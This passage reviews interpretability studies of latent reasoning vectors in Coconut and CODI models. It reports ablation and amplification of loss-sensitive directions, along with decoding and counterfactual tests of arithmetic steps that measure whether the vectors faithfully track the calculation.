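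Vectors that a model does not need can still affect its answers. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent step to which the loss was most sensitive. On the category puzzles, removing these directions changed little, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than doing the same to random directions. In arithmetic, removing them lowered every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. These directions therefore affect the models' answers, but the method does not show what they represent.

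Decoded arithmetic has the opposite problem, because its meaning is clear but its effect on the answer is uncertain. When their models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find a complete correct solution among the decoded words in 65% to 93% of cases, if they let the solution use numbers from the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases. To test individual steps, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should. For Coconut built on GPT-2, they could confirm every step of a solution in 93% of correct answers when they required at least one of three such changes to succeed, and in 67% when they required all three. This is good evidence that the vectors follow the calculation, although it doesn't prove that the answer depends on them. Coconut's result did not carry over well to a larger base model.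 With Llama-3.2-1B in place of GPT-2, its rate fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's changed by at most 8.
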